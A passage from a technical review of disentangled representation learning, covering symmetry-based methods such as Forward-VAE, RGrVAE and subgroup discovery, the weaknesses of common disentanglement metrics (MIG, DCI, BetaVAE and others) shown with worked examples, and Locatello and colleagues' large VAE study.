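$$A(a) = \begin{pmatrix} B & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix and training sets only the four entries of the $2 \times 2$ block $B$. A vertical step has its trainable entries in the other block. After training on 15,000 transitions, the blocks were close to rotations by 60 degrees, with a mean squared difference from the ideal matrices of the order of $10^{-4}$.

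Fixing the zeros and ones builds in which actions belong together and how many dimensions they need. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained all 16 entries instead, the code was still linear and equivariant, but they judged it entangled because changing one coordinate did not move the disc along just one axis. That test is stricter than the definition, which allows the subspaces to lie at an angle to the coordinate axes. In this run, transitions alone did not align the factors with the coordinates, but the code may still have had separate subspaces for them.

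They also tested whether such codes are useful for learning an *inverse model*, which predicts an action from the codes before and after it. They trained random forests, a standard type of classifier, on four codes: one from Forward-VAE, two from CCI-VAE (with two and four dimensions), and a two-dimensional one from an ordinary autoencoder. With enough data and a large enough classifier, all four gave 100% accuracy. The linear code from Forward-VAE did best when the classifier had to be small, and a disentangled but non-linear code did best when data were scarce.

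Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call these results preliminary and the advantage not very substantial. The comparison is also confounded, because Forward-VAE had already trained with the action labels that are the task's targets, while CCI-VAE had learned its codes from still pictures. The researchers did not test the linear code they had judged entangled, which would have shown whether disentanglement helps beyond linearity.

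### Learning the split as well

Quessard and colleagues replace the fixed blocks with a preference for simple actions. They write the matrix for each action as a product of rotations, one for every pair of latent dimensions. With four dimensions there are six pairs, so each action has six angles to learn. The model encodes one picture, applies the matrices for the next several actions, and decodes a prediction after each. A penalty adds up the squares of all of an action's angles except the largest, which encourages each action to rotate only one plane.

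In a 10×10 grid with wrap-around, the penalty worked as intended. Vertical steps rotated one plane of the representation by 36 degrees, and horizontal steps rotated another by the same amount. Without the penalty, the model still learned the wrap-around, but each action mixed all the dimensions. In a 5×5 grid, the disentangled model made better predictions over long sequences of actions than the entangled one. Both did better than a network that predicted each new picture directly from the last code and action.

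Simple actions don't guarantee disentanglement, though. *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) describes a case where the penalty doesn't favour a disentangled code over an entangled one. Suppose a world has three columns and four colours. A model can rotate the same plane by 120 degrees for a step right and by 90 degrees for a colour change. The 12 states are then 12 different points on one circle, and each action uses only one rotation, so the penalty is zero. But both factors share a plane, and no choice of subspaces separates them. Dang-Nhu and colleagues found codes of this type when they ran the method.

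Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, first checked whether ordinary VAEs learn linear codes without being trained to. They searched the codes of six VAE-based models of the moving-disc world for planes that the actions rotate. Predictions from all six were much less accurate than those from Forward-VAE. They also introduced an *independence score*, which equals 1 if actions from different subgroups always shift a code in perpendicular directions. Forward-VAE scored 0.93 and the other models between 0.29 and 0.81, with large differences between runs.

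They then removed the action labels. In their model, RGrVAE, a small network looks at two successive pictures and chooses one of several trainable matrices to explain the change. Because the choice is discrete, they trained this network by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = \|z - z_a\|^2 - \|\hat z_a - z_a\|^2.$$

Here $z$ and $z_a$ are the codes before and after the action, and $\hat z_a$ is the prediction. The reward is positive when applying the matrix gives a better prediction than assuming that nothing changed.

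RGrVAE scored 0.96 for independence in the disc world. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary VAE. RGrVAE learned a cycle of four orientations instead of the true ten, which Painter and colleagues attribute to squares and ovals looking the same after some rotations. The method needs pictures that are only a few actions apart. With photographs as backgrounds, training took about five times as long and sometimes got stuck in poor solutions unless the matrices learned much faster than the networks.

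A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, wondered whether the field was starting to overfit to cases as simple as a blob on a grid. Another asked how to choose the number of actions. Painter and colleagues found that extra matrices mostly went unused. When there were four true actions, between four and six matrices stayed active.

### Recovering the subgroups from transitions

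Dang-Nhu and colleagues replace the given decomposition with conditions on the agent's actions, and prove that transitions then show which actions belong to the same subgroup. They make three assumptions:

1. Different states of the world produce different observations.
2. Each available action belongs to exactly one subgroup of the true decomposition.
3. If two different actions $g$ and $g'$ belong to the same subgroup, repeating some available action $u$ at most $M$ times turns one into the other, for example $g = u^m g'$.

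They prove that no symmetry-based disentangled code can exist without the assumption about observations, except where states differ only in ways that no action ever reveals. An object hidden behind a screen is therefore a problem for every method of this kind, not only theirs.

The last assumption holds, for example, if a subgroup's available actions are a step and its inverse. A step right is the same as a step left followed by two steps right, so $r = r^2 r^{-1}$. To get from a colour change $c$ to a step right by repeating a single action $u$, $u^m$ would have to equal $r c^{-1}$, which changes both the object's position and its colour. No available action can do this, because each belongs to only one subgroup. An agent can therefore test whether two actions belong to the same subgroup by checking whether one of them, followed by repetitions of a single available action, gives the other.

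The theorem applies if the world has finitely many states, the data contain every possible transition, and the training loss converges to its minimum. At some point in training, two actions then belong to the same subgroup if and only if a distance between them falls below a threshold calculated from the encoder and the matrices. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a VAE with an unrestricted matrix $A_g$ for each action, so that $A_g$ applied to the code before the action predicts the code after it. This gives an equivariant code, but nothing separates the factors.
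2. Calculate how nearly the matrices satisfy a relation such as $A_g = A_u^m A_{g'}$ on the codes, taking the smallest error over all $u$ and $m$. Group the actions whose distance is below the threshold.
3. Train a second VAE that assigns each latent dimension to one group of actions. A mask forces each action's matrix to leave all other dimensions unchanged. The assignment starts out soft and becomes all-or-nothing during training.

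A further theorem shows that any code minimising the loss in the last step is linearly disentangled with respect to the subgroups that the actions generate. Unlike Forward-VAE, the model also learns how many dimensions to give each subgroup, which matters because different symmetries need different numbers of dimensions. In the paper's analysis, a factor with two values needs one dimension, a cycle of three or more values needs two, and the rearrangements of $n$ objects need $n - 1$.

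They tested the method in three environments with discrete actions. In coloured Flatland, a disc moves on a 5×5 grid with wrap-around, and its colour changes either in a cycle or by any rearrangement of the red, green and blue channels. COIL consists of photographs of two or three objects side by side, and the agent can rotate or rearrange the objects. 3DShapes shows an object in a room and has six factors, including the object's shape and size and the colour of the walls.

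The method grouped the actions correctly in every run on Flatland and COIL. In harder COIL worlds with three or four objects and less regular actions, it consistently succeeded once the data contained at least two actions from each state. The table gives the independence scores, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Full method | Given the true matrices | Rotations with a penalty | First step only | β-VAE | Untrained network |
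|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland, colour cycle | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Flatland, channel rearrangement | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| COIL, two objects | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| COIL, three objects | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 3DShapes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The model with the true matrices comes from Tonnaer and colleagues, and the rotations with a penalty come from Quessard and colleagues. A score of 0.8 is weak evidence of disentanglement, because even an untrained network scores above 0.5 and the first step alone reaches 0.89, although nothing in it separates the factors. The gap between the full method and the first step alone is wider on DCI, which measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. The full method scores at least 0.99 on DCI in every environment, while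 the first step alone scores between 0.15 and 0.58.

Disentanglement also improved predictions for new situations. Dang-Nhu and colleagues trained models on COIL transitions in which only the object on the far right could rotate, then tested them on the held-out transitions. With two objects, the full method had the same error on the training and held-out transitions, about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. The entangled model from the first step had an error of about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ on the training transitions and 0.05 on the held-out ones. This is stronger evidence that disentanglement is useful than the inverse-model task, because both models had trained on the same labelled actions. The mask explains much of the gain, since it prevents the effect of a rotation from depending on where the object stands.

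### What the agent must still be given

The agent needs a label for every action so that it can recognise when it repeats one. It must observe the whole state each time, and every action must have an inverse within the symmetry group. The inverse need not be one of the available actions. For example, in a grid with four columns that wraps around, an agent that can only step right can undo a step by taking three more.

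The strongest requirement is that each action affect only one factor. Dang-Nhu and colleagues show that other methods depend on it too. They changed the two-object COIL world so that each action combined moves from one, two or three subgroups. As the number of subgroups rose, the independence score of the rotation method fell from 0.94 to 0.83 to 0.74, and the score of a version of Tonnaer's method that learns its matrices fell from 0.99 to 0.84 to 0.69.

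This requirement also limits how far the theorem solves the problem of choosing a decomposition. Suppose an agent has one button that moves and repaints an object, and another that only repaints it. Each button belongs to one subgroup of the mixed position–colour decomposition, so the method would recover that decomposition and return a code that mixes position with colour. If the agent also had a button that only moves the object, the method would have no consistent answer. The combined button differs from the move-only button by one colour change and from the repaint-only button by one move, so the method would count it as close to both, although those two are not close to each other.

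Dang-Nhu and colleagues acknowledge that transitions can't determine the factors even when each action affects only one. For example, with wrap-around, an agent taking single steps along the axes of a 2×3 grid can't tell that world from a row of six squares where it jumps two or three squares at a time. The two worlds have the same group and their actions correspond exactly, but the grid has two position factors and the row has one. The paper's assumption about repeated actions rules out the row, so the method always finds two factors. The theorem therefore shows that the method recovers the decomposition built into a well-chosen set of actions, but not that those actions match the factors a person would name.

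The grouping step also works only for a finite list of actions. For MPI3D, a set of realistic images of a robot arm rotating about two axes, Dang-Nhu and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves. The masked model scored 0.97 for independence but only 0.53 on DCI.

### Methods that need less, and symmetries that hold only in places

Other recent methods also take part of the structure as given. *MIRROR* (2026) learns from recorded robot data how a symmetry group acts on observations and actions, but it must be given the group. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) specifies in advance which coordinates each action must leave unchanged.

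*Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) describes a method that needs no action labels, but does need batches of before-and-after pairs that share the same unknown action. The paper proves that the method recovers the latent space and the action matrices up to an invertible linear map. The symmetry definition allows such a map, but the map can hide the subspaces, and someone would still have to work out which actions belong together. When the method predicted the effect of an action on pictures of simple shapes, the correct picture was among its five best matches out of 20,000 in 99.9% of cases.

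A model can also learn which coordinates a known transformation changes. In *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025) train a model on images before and after a labelled rotation, with a mask that divides the code into a part that rotates and a part that stays fixed. For handwritten digits, a classifier identified the digit with 93% accuracy from the rotating part but only 20% from the fixed part. They take this as a sign of successful separation, but rotating an image doesn't change which digit someone wrote, so one would expect the digit's identity to be in the fixed part. Although the mask kept orientation out of the fixed part, the rotating part still contained the digit's identity.

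All these methods assume that a symmetry works the same way everywhere. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that adding an obstacle to the grid breaks the symmetries near it but not elsewhere. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) proposes replacing groups with *groupoids*, in which every transformation is still reversible but applies only between particular states. Two transformations can be composed only if one ends where the other begins. The paper's agent looks for states whose surroundings have the same structure and shares what it learns between them. In large environments with many partial symmetries, it learned faster than standard Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method. But it does not learn a disentangled code from images, so how to split local symmetries into factors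 remains open.

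## Do the benchmark scores measure what the definitions say?

Researchers test whether a code is disentangled with a *disentanglement metric*, which scores the code by comparing it with factors they already know. The common metrics all give the highest score to a code with one factor in each coordinate. Their scores differ for most other codes, and several metrics give zero to codes that are disentangled under the symmetry definition.

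### The datasets

Locatello and colleagues used five basic sets of small images, which also appear in many later papers.

| Dataset | Images | Factors, with the number of values of each |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | colour of floor, wall and object (10 each), object size (8), object shape (4), camera angle (15) |
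| Cars3D | 17,568 | car model (183), camera elevation (4), direction of view (24) |
| SmallNORB | 48,600 | category of toy (5), toy within the category (10), camera elevation (9), direction of view (18), lighting (6) |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 | object colour (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two angles of a robot arm (40 each) |

dSprites, Shapes3D (also called 3DShapes) and Cars3D come from computer graphics, SmallNORB consists of photographs, and MPI3D has both photographed and simulated versions.

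Each dataset contains one image for every combination of factor values. dSprites, for example, has $3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$ images. The factors of a randomly chosen image are therefore independent, and all values of each factor are equally likely. This is rarely true of real images. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, give the example of fruit, whose colour depends on its type. Locatello and colleagues made dSprites harder by adding unlisted sources of variation, such as random colours or noisy backgrounds, but the listed factors remained independent.

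These datasets are also a poor match for the symmetry definition. Positions in dSprites don't wrap around from one edge to the opposite one, and sizes have a minimum and a maximum, so changes in position and size don't form a group in any obvious way. Tonnaer and colleagues left the standard datasets out of their experiments because those datasets lack a clear group structure.

### How the scores are computed

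Two of the scores depend on holding a factor fixed. For the *BetaVAE score*, one picks a factor at random and samples 64 pairs of images that agree on it, while all the other factors vary. For each coordinate, one then averages the absolute difference between the two codes over the pairs. This average should be small for coordinates that encode the fixed factor. A linear classifier predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

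To compute the *FactorVAE score*, one takes 64 images with the same value of the chosen factor, divides each coordinate's variance over these images by its variance over the whole dataset, and records the coordinate with the smallest ratio. A majority vote then links each coordinate to a factor, and the score is how often this link is correct. With $K$ factors, guessing gives $1/K$ on both scores, not zero.

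The other common scores first estimate a table of how strongly each factor is related to each coordinate, and then condense the table into one number. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(z_k)} \Big( I(\hat z_{j_k}; z_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(\hat z_j; z_k) \Big).$$

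Here $\hat z_{j_k}$ is the coordinate most informative about factor $z_k$, and dividing by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$ puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. A factor gets a high score if one coordinate is much more informative about it than any other.

*Separated attribute predictability* (SAP) also takes the gap between the best and second-best coordinates, but measures how well each predicts the factor. The measure is the share of variance that a linear regression explains ($R^2$) for a numerical factor, and a classifier's accuracy for a categorical one.

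*DCI*, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, consists of three scores. One trains a predictor for each factor, usually a random forest or boosted trees, and records the importance $R_{kj}$ of coordinate $j$ for predicting factor $k$. The disentanglement score asks how concentrated each coordinate's importance is on a single factor:

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{kj} \log_K p_{kj}, \qquad p_{kj} = \frac{R_{kj}}{\sum_{i} R_{ij}}.$$

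The overall score is an average of the $D_j$, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Completeness is the same calculation for each factor across the coordinates, so it measures compactness. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

The *Modularity score* also works coordinate by coordinate, using mutual information. If $k^*$ is the factor about which coordinate $j$ reveals most, the coordinate scores

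$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k \neq k^*} I(\hat z_j; z_k)^2}{(K-1)\, I(\hat z_j; z_{k^*})^2},$$

and the result is the plain average over coordinates. This formula is lenient when there are many factors. A coordinate that mixes two of five factors equally and ignores the rest gets 0.75, compared with 0.57 from the DCI formula.

Work on identifiability more often uses the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). To compute it, one correlates every true latent variable with every learned coordinate, pairs variables with coordinates so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. Rank correlations suit continuous variables best, because a continuous, reversible relabelling of a variable either preserves or reverses its order, which leaves the absolute rank correlation unchanged.

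The *Amari distance*, which comes from linear ICA, starts from the matrix $P$ that links true sources to recovered ones. In one common scaling it is

$$\frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \left[ \sum_i \left( \frac{\sum_j |P_{ij}|}{\max_j |P_{ij}|} - 1 \right) + \sum_j \left( \frac{\sum_i |P_{ij}|}{\max_i |P_{ij}|} - 1 \right) \right].$$

The distance is zero exactly when every row and column of $P$ has one non-zero entry. For nonlinear models, $P$ can be the Jacobian of the learned code with respect to the true factors, with the distance averaged over the data. The averaged distance is then a numerical version of the Jacobian test.

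### Rotating a perfect code by 45 degrees

Suppose only column $x$ and colour $c$ vary in the grid world, each with four equally likely values. Rotating the code $(x, c)$ by 45 degrees gives $x + c$ and $x - c$, apart from their order and scale, which don't affect mutual information. This is the earlier entangled code without the row. The table gives the mutual information in bits.

| Factor | $x$ | $c$ | $x + c$ | $x - c$ |
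|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 2 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Colour | 0 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The sum $x + c$ takes seven values with unequal probabilities and has an entropy of 2.66 bits. Once the column is known, 2 bits of uncertainty remain in the sum, so the sum carries 0.66 bits of information about the column.

Before the rotation, each factor has a gap of $(2 - 0)/2 = 1$, so MIG is 1. After the rotation, the two most informative coordinates tie for each factor, so MIG is 0. DCI can also use mutual information as its importance weight, a variation that Locatello and colleagues tested. In that case, each coordinate's weights change from $(1, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The second pair has entropy 1, so disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.

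The symmetry definition allows linear mixtures, so it counts both codes as disentangled. MIG and DCI follow the stricter definition, in which each coordinate depends on only one factor.

Two more codes show that this isn't the only difference. One is the circular code $(i^x, i^c)$, with each complex number stored as two real numbers. The other is $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$, which is entangled with respect to column and colour.

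| Code | Disentangled under the symmetry definition | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | SAP | DCI, from mutual information | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x,\ c)$ | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x+c,\ x-c)$ | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $(i^x,\ i^c)$ | yes, and linearly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ | no | 1 | about 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the circular code satisfies the linear version of the definition, yet it scores zero on MIG and SAP. Each of its two position coordinates carries 1.5 of the 2 bits of information about the column, so there is no gap between them. The entangled code in the last row scores higher on both. It also gets a perfect DCI score, because $c - x \bmod 4$ on its own carries no information about either factor, and DCI gives no weight to a coordinate with no importance. If the weights came from a predictor that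 used both coordinates equally to predict colour, DCI would be only 0.31.

The rotated code has a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.71, although each of its coordinates mixes the two factors equally. For two factors, an MCC of about 0.7 can therefore mean complete mixing. The Amari distance for the same code is 1, its maximum.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) reached a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis, finding that existing metrics do not always give high scores to disentangled codes or low scores to entangled ones.

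### Which scores lower the mark for a spread-out factor?

Carbonneau and colleagues tested the metrics on constructed codes, so that no learning method could affect the results. One code stored each of four independent angles as a cosine and a sine. It scored 1.0 on BetaVAE, FactorVAE, Modularity and DCI disentanglement (with random forests), 0.7 on DCI completeness, and 0.0 on MIG. Storing four copies of each factor lowered completeness to 0.4 but left MIG at 0.0, so MIG does not distinguish two coordinates per factor from four.

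The cosine–sine code scored 0.6 on SAP, but that score depends on where the angle's zero is placed. For angles from 0 to 360 degrees, a linear regression explains about 61% of the angle's variance from its sine and none from its cosine, although the two are equally informative. If the same angles were measured from a point 45 degrees further round, the two shares would be equal, and the SAP score, which is the gap between them, would be zero.

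MIG, SAP and DCI completeness therefore measure compactness, which the symmetry definition doesn't require. DCI disentanglement and Modularity let a factor use several coordinates, but still require each coordinate to belong to a single factor. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity matters more in practice than compactness, and that a good metric should not change when someone rotates a perfect code. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) also rejects the popular scores when a code spreads each property over a long vector. It proposes instead to swap part of the code and check whether other properties of the decoded object change.

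Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, defend requiring one coordinate per factor. They argue that if a factor may occupy any subset of coordinates, the number of subsets to search grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and a person looking at a single coordinate may be unable to interpret it. These are good reasons to prefer compact codes for interpretation, but they don't help with factors such as orientation in three dimensions, which no single coordinate can represent continuously.

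### How far do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues ranked thousands of trained models by each score and compared the rankings. On dSprites and two of its variants, all the scores they had tested by 2019 except Modularity were strongly correlated. On the other datasets, the correlations were mild. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. The later version of the study added Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score, which, like Modularity, agreed poorly with the other scores.

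One likely reason for Modularity's odd behaviour is that it gives every coordinate the same weight. The models had ten latent dimensions, more than any dataset had factors, so some coordinates could go unused. For an unused coordinate, dividing by the largest mutual information turns tiny chance differences into a substantial score. Carbonneau and colleagues found that Modularity scores were too high in most of their experiments, even for codes made of pure noise.

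Even metrics whose scores are highly correlated can rank individual models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when their coordinates are changed one at a time. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

To find out why, they separated the two stages of the calculation. When they applied different formulas to the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness always agreed closely, as one would expect from three measures of compactness, but DCI disentanglement agreed with them less well. When they kept the formula and changed how they estimated the table, the rankings of models also changed. The strong agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement therefore doesn't mean that they measure the same property. Locatello and colleagues recommend applying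 the DCI formula to both tree importance and mutual information. The entangled code above scores 1 with one and 0.31 with the other, so using both would reveal a problem.

The choice of metric can also change which model a researcher picks. Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 36 combinations of settings on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, then ranked the models by each metric. Many pairs of rankings were only weakly correlated, and some were inversely correlated.

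### Entanglement that the scores miss

The rotated code scored only 0.5 on BetaVAE because there were two factors. With more factors, mixed codes can get nearly perfect scores. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code for eight factors in which each coordinate was an equal mixture of two factors, and it scored perfectly on BetaVAE. Fixing any one factor reduced the differences in a pair of coordinates unique to that factor, so the classifier could still identify the factor. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) reports a similar failure with a rotated code, which scored 0.96 on BetaVAE, 0.34 on FactorVAE, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement.

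Zhang and Sugiyama derive their own metrics from the logical definition of modularity. One metric is the variance of the part of the code assigned to a factor when that factor is held fixed and the others vary. It is zero exactly when the code is modular. A constant code also scores zero, so they measure informativeness separately. MIG and DCI give a constant code zero, their lowest score, but that score doesn't show whether the code lacks information or mixes factors.

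Mahon and colleagues identify two other weaknesses. First, most metrics match each factor with its most informative coordinate, even if this assigns one coordinate to two factors. In their example, each image shows a blue or yellow square or circle. One coordinate predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, and the other is noise. If the second coordinate comes to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the model is closer to having one coordinate for each factor, but MIG, SAP and DCI all fall.

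The second weakness is that scores based on single coordinates can't detect information that is only available from several coordinates together. If a factor is the exclusive-or of two binary coordinates, neither coordinate alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it. The representation $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ is a similar example with four values instead of two.

Their alternatives assign a different coordinate to each factor. *Single-neuron classification* measures how accurately that coordinate alone predicts the factor, and *neuron knockout* measures how much a neural network's accuracy falls without it. For a β-VAE on Shapes3D, a network given the whole code predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy, and removing the assigned coordinate lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Most of the information about each factor was therefore also available in the other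 coordinates.

Mahon and colleagues also tested whether the metrics predict how well a classifier recognises new combinations of shape and size from the code. Across three datasets, their new metric, single-neuron classification, correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on this task, compared with 0.57 for MIG, 0.49 for the combined DCI score and 0.31 for SAP. But accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D was mostly near chance, so these correlations partly reflect differences between datasets. On Shapes3D alone, DCI completeness correlated at 0.82 and MIG at 0.80, close to the new metric's 0.85. With only six models, these results are weak evidence that the new metric predicts generalisation better.

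### Dependent factors and small samples

A perfect code can score below 1 when the factors are related. In the earlier example, where an object's colour number equals its column with probability 0.7, the column gives 0.64 bits of information about the colour. The code $(x, c)$ still has one factor in each coordinate, but its MIG falls from 1 to 0.68, and its DCI disentanglement computed from mutual information falls from 1 to 0.20. DCI disentanglement computed from tree importance could still be 1, because a tree that predicts colour from the colour coordinate does not need the column coordinate.

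*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds in simulations that when some factors are functions of others, the resulting predictability affects metric scores as if it were a property of the code. The mean correlation coefficient was reliable across sample sizes, but $R^2$, DCI and MIG needed about 500 samples or more to be so. Locatello and colleagues likewise found that their scores were stable with 10,000 labelled examples and much less stable with 100.

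When factors cause one another, researchers may also want to check whether the learned variables have the right causal graph. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) shows that an entangled code can get a perfect score for its graph, so this check can't replace a comparison with the true factors. Despite these problems, MIG, DCI and SAP are still widely used. *Disentanglement in Difference*, for example, uses all three on dSprites and Shapes3D.

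### A score for linear symmetry-based disentanglement

Tonnaer and colleagues designed a metric to test the linear symmetry definition directly. Suppose every image $x_n$ results from applying a known transformation $g_n$ to one base image. If the encoder $h$ is equivariant, undoing each transformation in the code must always lead back to the code of the base image. With a matrix $\rho(g)$ for every transformation, the score is the spread that remains:

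$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\| \rho(g_n)^{-1} h(x_n) - M \big\|^2, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(g_n)^{-1} h(x_n).$$

The full definition takes the smallest value over all linearly disentangled choices of $\rho$, and a perfect score is zero. It scales distances so that shrinking the code doesn't lower the score.

Checking every possible $\rho$ is impractical, so for factors that rotate in a plane they compute an upper bound:

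1. For each subgroup, subtract from every code the average over that subgroup's transformations, with the other factors held fixed. The variation that remains should come from this subgroup.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions with the most remaining variation, and project the codes onto them.
3. Rotate each projected code back by $\omega$ times its known angle, trying whole numbers such as those from $-10$ to 10 for $\omega$, and keep the smallest spread.
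4. Average the results over the subgroups.

In the circular code of the grid world, rotating the values for the four columns back by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees brings them all to 1, so the spread is zero. The plain code puts the columns on a line, and no rotation brings them together. If the codes are scaled to have a mean squared distance of 1 from their centre, the best $\omega$ leaves a spread of 0.6. The code $(x+c,\ x-c)$ also gets 0.6, because the first two steps find the subspaces whatever their orientation. *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that a perfect circular code still scored practically zero after a random linear transformation.

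The score also inherits a gap in the definition, since a constant code gets a perfect zero.

Tonnaer and colleagues compared this score with six standard ones on images of objects that rotate, change hue or move with wrap-around. None of the ordinary VAE-based methods did well on the new score, though they sometimes did well on the others. Codes with good linear symmetry scores usually also did well on BetaVAE, FactorVAE, Modularity and DCI disentanglement. They did badly on MIG and SAP, which penalise codes that spread a factor over two coordinates, as a cyclic factor requires. Tonnaer and colleagues concluded that standard methods usually do not achieve linear symmetry-based disentanglement and that standard metrics usually do not measure it. Their own method did best, but it was trained on labelled transformations with a loss derived from the same score.

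### What every score needs to know

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores need images in which a chosen factor stays fixed, and getting these normally requires the program that generates the data or a fully labelled dataset. MIG, SAP, DCI and Modularity need the value of every factor they assess. The mean correlation coefficient needs the true latent variables, the Amari distance needs the true mixing function, and the linear symmetry score needs the transformations between images. As Locatello and colleagues point out, choosing a model's settings by any of these scores is therefore a form of supervision, even if the model trains without labels.

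A score calculated only from pictures and their codes cannot show in general that a code is disentangled. The impossibility theorem implies that two generative models can produce the same pictures even though the code is disentangled for only one of them, and the score would be the same for both.

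## What did large experiments with unsupervised methods find?

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether the biases of existing methods suit the usual datasets. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on images alone, then used the datasets' labels to score the resulting codes. Some runs separated the factors well, but no method did so reliably. They also had no dependable way to tell the good runs from the bad ones without labels.

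### Six methods, seven datasets and 50 seeds

The study compares six variants of the VAE. Each changes the training objective in one way, and a single number sets the strength of the change.

| Method | Change to the VAE objective | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the price on departures from the prior by β | β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | holds the departure from the prior near a target that rises during training | final target = 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
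| FactorVAE | adds a penalty on total correlation, which a second network estimates | weight = 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | adds the same penalty, with a direct estimate from each batch of images | weight = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | penalises correlation between the encoder's means | weight = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | penalises correlation between sampled codes | weight = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

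AnnealedVAE is another name for CCI-VAE. The total correlation that FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise is hard to compute, because it compares real codes with codes whose coordinates vary independently. FactorVAE's second network learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones that take each coordinate from a different image. The two DIP-VAE variants push a covariance matrix $C$ towards the identity matrix with the penalty

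$$\lambda_{od} \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 + \lambda_d \sum_i (C_{ii} - 1)^2.$$

The first sum discourages correlation between coordinates, and the second keeps the variance of each coordinate near 1.

Locatello and colleagues trained each of the six methods at six strengths with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. They used dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and the three harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. This gave $6 \times 6 \times 50 \times 7 = 12{,}600$ models. All used the same convolutional architecture, ten latent dimensions and 300,000 training steps. The researchers fixed the strengths before seeing any results. Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor of the time.

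In the extended version, Locatello and colleagues added the MPI3D dataset and the interventional robustness score, and trained more than 14,000 models in total. The many repetitions address a weakness of earlier papers, which often reported one well-chosen setting and run. Such a result shows that a good model exists, but not how to find it without labels.

### Uncorrelated samples from correlated means

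Most of the penalties above apply to the random samples that the decoder receives during training, but afterwards researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the code.

Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both the sampled codes and the mean codes by fitting a Gaussian distribution to 10,000 of each. This method detects correlations but can miss other forms of dependence. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples but substantially raised that of the means. For FactorVAE, the total correlation of the means rose less. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly, kept their total correlation consistently low.

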